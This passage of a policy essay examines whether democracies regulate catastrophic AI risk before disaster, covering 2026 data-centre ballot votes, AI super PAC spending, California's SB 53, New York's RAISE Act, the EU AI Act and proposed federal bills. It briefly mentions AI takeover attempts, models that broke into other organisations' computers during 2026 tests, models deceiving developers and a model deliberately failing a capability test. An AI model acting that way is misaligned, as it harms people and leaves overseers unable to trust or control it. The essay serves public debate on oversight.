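| An AI tries to seize power and fails | Nearly everyone | Yes, if people recognise the attempt and developers disclose it. |
| People gradually lose control to AI systems | Everyone, but with less and less power | At first, then less each year. |
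| An AI kills everyone | Nobody | No. |

None of this shows how likely each harm is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Someone can accept that people could not learn from extinction and still think it far less likely than a pandemic. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that any terrible enough event would end in extinction. People live in many different places and conditions, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why none of them would survive.

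A failed attempt to seize power would be the most informative of these events. Gradual release gives people a real chance to learn if AIs are likely to try before they can succeed, but years of good behaviour prove much less if AIs are likely to wait until they can. Developers cannot be sure which to expect, and the lack of any such attempt so far is consistent with both.

Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems, which would also help if developers had only one attempt to get safety right. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are much harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, partly because defenders everywhere could use them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a developer who released a sufficiently dangerous model could never take it back.

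## Have voters and lawmakers acted on AI risk before a disaster?

The American elections of 3 November 2026 gave some indication of whether voters will press for laws to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no survivors. By then people blamed AI for computer break-ins, a suicide and rising electricity bills, but it had not caused anything on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Voters focused on the electricity bills. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union had already passed fairly mild laws about AI catastrophes.

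### Votes against data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and often water. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters still voted to overturn each of them.

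Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures on data centres in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, cites Ballotpedia's count of 41 contests, in which that side also lost only one. Citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

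The voters' main reasons were energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Households can feel these harms and complain about them.

However, Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that some Ohio communities voted for restrictions before any project had arrived, because they had seen what happened to their neighbours. Voters can evidently act before a harm reaches them. But these voters learned from other places, as Californians learned from New Orleans, and nobody could learn about extinction that way.

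The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota. Under the proposed rule, large industrial projects would have needed a public hearing and a review by independent experts before winning approval, but roughly three in four of the 430 people who voted said no. The measure did not mention data centres. Across the country, restrictions that named data centres on the ballot averaged 76% support, and the rest averaged 64%. One small town is weak evidence, but its voters rejected a general procedure for checking dangers in advance on the same day that other towns voted to keep out data centres.

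These votes will do little to reduce catastrophic risk. A ban in one town does not require anyone to test an AI model, and the company can usually build somewhere else. If bans became common enough to make computing power scarce, they might slow AI development, but they would slow both careful and careless developers.

### What the AI industry's money bought

Super PACs are American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). They belong to two camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.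 Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. He lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June. Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First had spent about $15 million to support him.

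This could frighten other legislators, which was part of the aim. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters in the district opposed it. Elsewhere, attacking AI money became a campaign theme. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and said afterwards that he would keep working on AI policy in the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

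Both networks became cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. When the networks took sides in close races, they chose candidates more by party than by AI policy. The table shows four races in which one of the networks backed the Republican.

| Race | Who backed the Republican | Amount | Did the Republican win? |
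|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied group | $4.8 million | No |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 | No |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | $857,000 | No |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Yes |

In Florida, Leading the Future, which wanted weaker AI rules, spent about $260,000 on the Democrat. The Democrat beat the candidate backed by supporters of stronger rules, probably because it was a good year for Democrats.

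### Was it a vote about AI at all?

Republicans did badly almost everywhere in 2026. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by the president. Measuring AI's effect on the results requires separating it from this national swing.

Several popular readings of the 2026 midterms don't establish that voters acted on AI risk. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI "boosters" on its own scale. This suggests that voters punished boosters only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who won. If 80% of all Republicans in close seats were boosters, about 12 of 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the vote. The losses may also reflect the broader Democratic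 sweep. Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026) reports that several high-profile candidates backed by the cryptocurrency industry's campaign groups lost in it too, although those groups spent more than $170 million.

Polls of voters disagree about how much AI mattered, mostly because they asked different questions. Brent Buchanan, a pollster whose firm Cygnal works for Republicans, said at the webinar Mills describes that AI was the main influence on just 1% of votes, the lowest share of any option. Yet Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. A voter may have several top issues but only one main reason for their choice, which was usually something other than AI. In a survey of about 80,000 voters in all fifty states, about four in ten chose the economy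 as the most important issue facing the country and three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

Data centres were part of the argument about the economy. Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against them, far more than the AI super PACs spent on everything. A Democratic consultant told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", since builders got tax breaks while voters' bills rose. Lundry, who built a website tracking the ballot measures, likewise calls it an affordability election, with data centres as the part voters could see. A CBS News (2026) exit poll in Ohio's Senate race found that people who opposed data centres in their community voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, but so did people who thought the economy was doing badly.

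Critics of the industry see a larger revolt. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts AI, data centres and "tech oligarchs" among the biggest losers. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, although several candidates it backed also lost. The largest crypto network claimed a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that it reached this figure by counting dozens of safe seats. Before the election, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had conceded that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

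The ballot measures are better evidence than the congressional races because they had no party label and their margins were too wide for a national swing to explain. But they only show how people voted on data centres. To find out whether voters punish politicians for their views on AI safety, researchers would have to compare candidates from the same party and similar seats who took different positions on it.

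### What people think of superintelligence

When pollsters ask directly, many Americans say they oppose building superintelligent AI. At the end of September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it described as a system that would outdo people at almost any mental task, from persuading others to doing science. Of those voters, 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In a CNN poll the same month, more than 75% of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

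These answers do not show how many people had extinction in mind. A voter might oppose superintelligence because it would take their job, for example. The question also did not mention downsides, such as slower medical research or a weaker economy, and people tend to support prevention more in surveys than when they vote. Even so, the public does seem to worry about a catastrophe before one happens.

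Americans also seem to want someone to regulate AI, even if Congress will not. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) ran three surveys in 2025, each of 1,000 or 2,000 voters, on federal plans to override state AI laws. It found overwhelming opposition in both parties, and in one survey opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. The institute campaigns for AI safeguards, so its wording deserves scrutiny, but wording alone probably does not explain margins that wide.

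Opinions like these affect elections only if voters rank them above other concerns. In March 2026, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* urged organisers to look beyond "the locally salient topic of datacenters" to other harms from AI. By November, they had mostly not done so. Opposing a data centre was likely to win a politician votes, but proposing safety tests for AI models was likely to earn only mild approval and might attract several million dollars of hostile advertising.

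### Laws that did not wait

In 2024 the California legislature acted before any disaster by passing SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. He agreed in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and was not based on enough evidence.

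A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

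The law's most extensive requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it does not allow the state to stop a release, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to these requirements.

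The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, and she signed it that December. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

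The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its effects could spread widely through society. Since August 2025, developers of new such models have had to test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. The Commission can also demand access to a model, test it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

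The European duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory. Yet several of the break-ins of 2026 happened during developers' own tests. California's law is weaker, but it does require developers to provide information about such models.

None of these laws followed an AI catastrophe, so democracies can legislate against one in advance. They did so under the same conditions that helped with asteroids and ozone. Only a few companies had to change what they did, the changes were cheap, and some of those companies did not object. When a bill would have let the state keep a product off the market, governors vetoed the bill or negotiated that power out of it.

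### The bills before Congress

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals for federal rules that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

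Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would include that blocking power but would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

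The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

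| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Strongest measure that acts before harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers must publish a safety plan and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with a dedicated state office |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Developers must test models and reduce risks, and the Commission can order a withdrawal |
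| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Nobody could build superintelligence |

All seven include at least one measure that applies before harm occurs. Their reporting duties apply only after something has gone wrong, as does a rule in the SAFE AI draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Liability would not deter anyone from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to collect damages, so the measures in the table matter most for that risk.

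### How the main instruments work

An incident reporting system defines what a company must report and sets a deadline for telling an agency, which can compare reports from different companies, warn the others and ask for new rules. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. An incident without injuries counts mainly if the model deceived its own developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 hurt nobody, so SB 53 might not have required a report of those break-ins, although a system designed to learn from near misses would.

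A published safety plan states which dangers the company will look for, how it will test for them, what result would worry it and what it would do in response. Anybody can then compare the company's conduct with the plan. Because the law requires a plan, a company cannot escape scrutiny by promising nothing. But a company that writes its own plan has a reason to keep it vague, because nobody can easily prove that it broke a vague promise.

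In independent testing, people who do not profit from an AI model's release try to make it do dangerous things. The developer gives them access to the model, ideally with its safeguards switched off, and they report what they find before the public can use it. The testers need enough time and access, and somebody other than the developer should choose them. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, companies should use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

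Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the company. The company must submit evidence and wait until a regulator is satisfied, as a drug manufacturer does, whereas the other instruments let it release its model unless someone finds a reason to stop it. The regulator can insist on better evidence before anyone is exposed to the danger. Approval may not help if the danger arises while the company is still developing the model.

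Limits triggered by measured capabilities work more like NASA's rule on asteroid warnings. Legislators or regulators choose a test and a threshold in advance, for example whether a model can copy itself to another computer without help. Developers repeat the test as the model improves. If the model crosses the threshold, they must take a precaution agreed on earlier, such as tighter security or a halt to training. Agreeing early avoids an argument about whether to act while a valuable product is waiting for release. But people can still dispute whether the test was a good one, and a model that detects the test might deliberately fail it.

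| Instrument | What people can judge before a catastrophe | Cost if the danger turns out to be small |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | How a company handles its smaller failures | Staff time and some embarrassment |
| Published safety plans | Whether a company keeps its promises | Staff time, and perhaps some trade secrets |
| Independent testing | What a model can do, and whether its safeguards work | Fees, a delay of weeks and a slightly higher risk of theft |
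| Approval before release | Whether the evidence satisfied a regulator | Months without a useful product |
| Limits triggered by capabilities | Whether a company stopped where it had to | Little below the threshold, but possibly a great deal above it |

Incident reporting is the weakest basis for judging companies by their actions, because it depends on a failure that people survive. The other measures let voters and officials criticise a company before it has hurt anyone. Capability limits are perhaps the easiest for ordinary voters to follow. Most people could understand that a company exceeded an agreed limit and carried on, even though few could assess a hundred-page safety plan.

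### What would a mistaken precaution cost?

Reporting and published plans are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the danger is remote. Requiring approval before release is harder to justify. Suppose a model would bring society $40 billion of benefits a year, so a three-month review would cost $10 billion in lost benefits. Suppose also that a review would prevent half of the disasters such models would otherwise cause. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the review is worthwhile only if the model has at least a 2% chance of causing it. For extinction, using Posner's figure of $600 trillion, a chance of about 1 in 30,000 is enough.

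If the chance of extinction is really 1 in 300,000, the delay does ten times as much harm as good. Nobody can currently tell whether the chance is that low, so the calculation cannot settle whether to require approval. It does show that a reasonable person could oppose an approval requirement meant to prevent survivable disasters but support one meant to prevent extinction.

When regulation delays an AI product, the developer can name the revenue it lost, and its customers can see foreigners using a product they cannot buy. Patients who would have benefited from faster medical research may not realise it, but their loss is just as real, and opponents of early regulation are right to count it.

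### The case against acting early

Rules written without experience may cover the wrong AI systems. California and the EU both decide which models to regulate by counting the calculations used in training, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and neither threshold measures danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, and they can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which does not affect the count. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold while a harmless one exceeds it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a similar problem. According to an article in Reason, the wording of its list of precursor traits would make some of today's AI illegal.

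Regulation may also protect large firms from competition. A safety plan that costs $5 million a year to write and carry out takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it. Anthropic supported SB 53 and helps to fund Public First, but a company might do these things because it believed its own warnings as well as to burden its rivals.

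California's law addresses this objection by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its requirements. But this means a small company that trained a dangerous model would have lighter duties than a large company with a safe one. It might be better to lower the cost of compliance for small companies, for instance by having the government pay for their tests, than to exempt them.

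Leading the Future's main complaint is that companies will face a different law in every state. One national standard would be simpler, but Congress has not agreed on one, so overriding the state laws now would leave most of the country without any rules on catastrophic AI risk. The three main bills in Congress do not satisfy the industry because they would add federal powers while leaving stronger state laws in place.

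Bans and pauses face a stronger objection. If the United States stopped developing advanced AI and China did not, the danger would remain and Americans would have less influence over it. Supporters of a ban can reply that the Montreal Protocol also began with a few countries, but CFCs had cheap substitutes, and no government thought that CFCs would help a rival dominate it. The objection is much weaker against requiring safety plans and incident reports, which hardly slow a company down.

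### Rules that expire or tighten

Legislatures can act before a disaster without making the rules permanent. They can pass a rule that expires after, say, three years unless they vote to renew it. If the danger turns out to be exaggerated, the burden ends without a repeal. They can also start with light duties and add heavier ones when models reach certain capabilities. SB 53 takes a modest step in this direction by requiring California's technology department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. The European Commission can adjust its own threshold without a new law.

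The laws now in force mostly require companies to disclose information, which gives regulators some of the experience that critics say they lack. The case for requiring approval before release will be weaker if a few years of reports and tests reveal nothing alarming, and stronger if they reveal models that deceive their developers. In the second case, legislators will be able to build on the existing laws and reports.

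Regulators relaxed the guidelines on genetic engineering after some years without an accident, but a few such years are little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that nobody would survive. Regulators should loosen a rule against such a catastrophe because tests have improved or researchers understand the models better, not merely because nothing has happened yet.

Expiry dates also favour rules with active supporters. Congress has repeatedly renewed its support for terrorism insurance because insurers, banks and builders all ask for it. A rule to prevent an AI catastrophe would have few victims' families to defend it, and the companies that paid to comply with it would know exactly when to lobby against renewal. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a review on a fixed date but keeping the rule in force unless they vote to end it. Opponents would then need a public vote to end the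 rule, and voters could object before any disaster happened.
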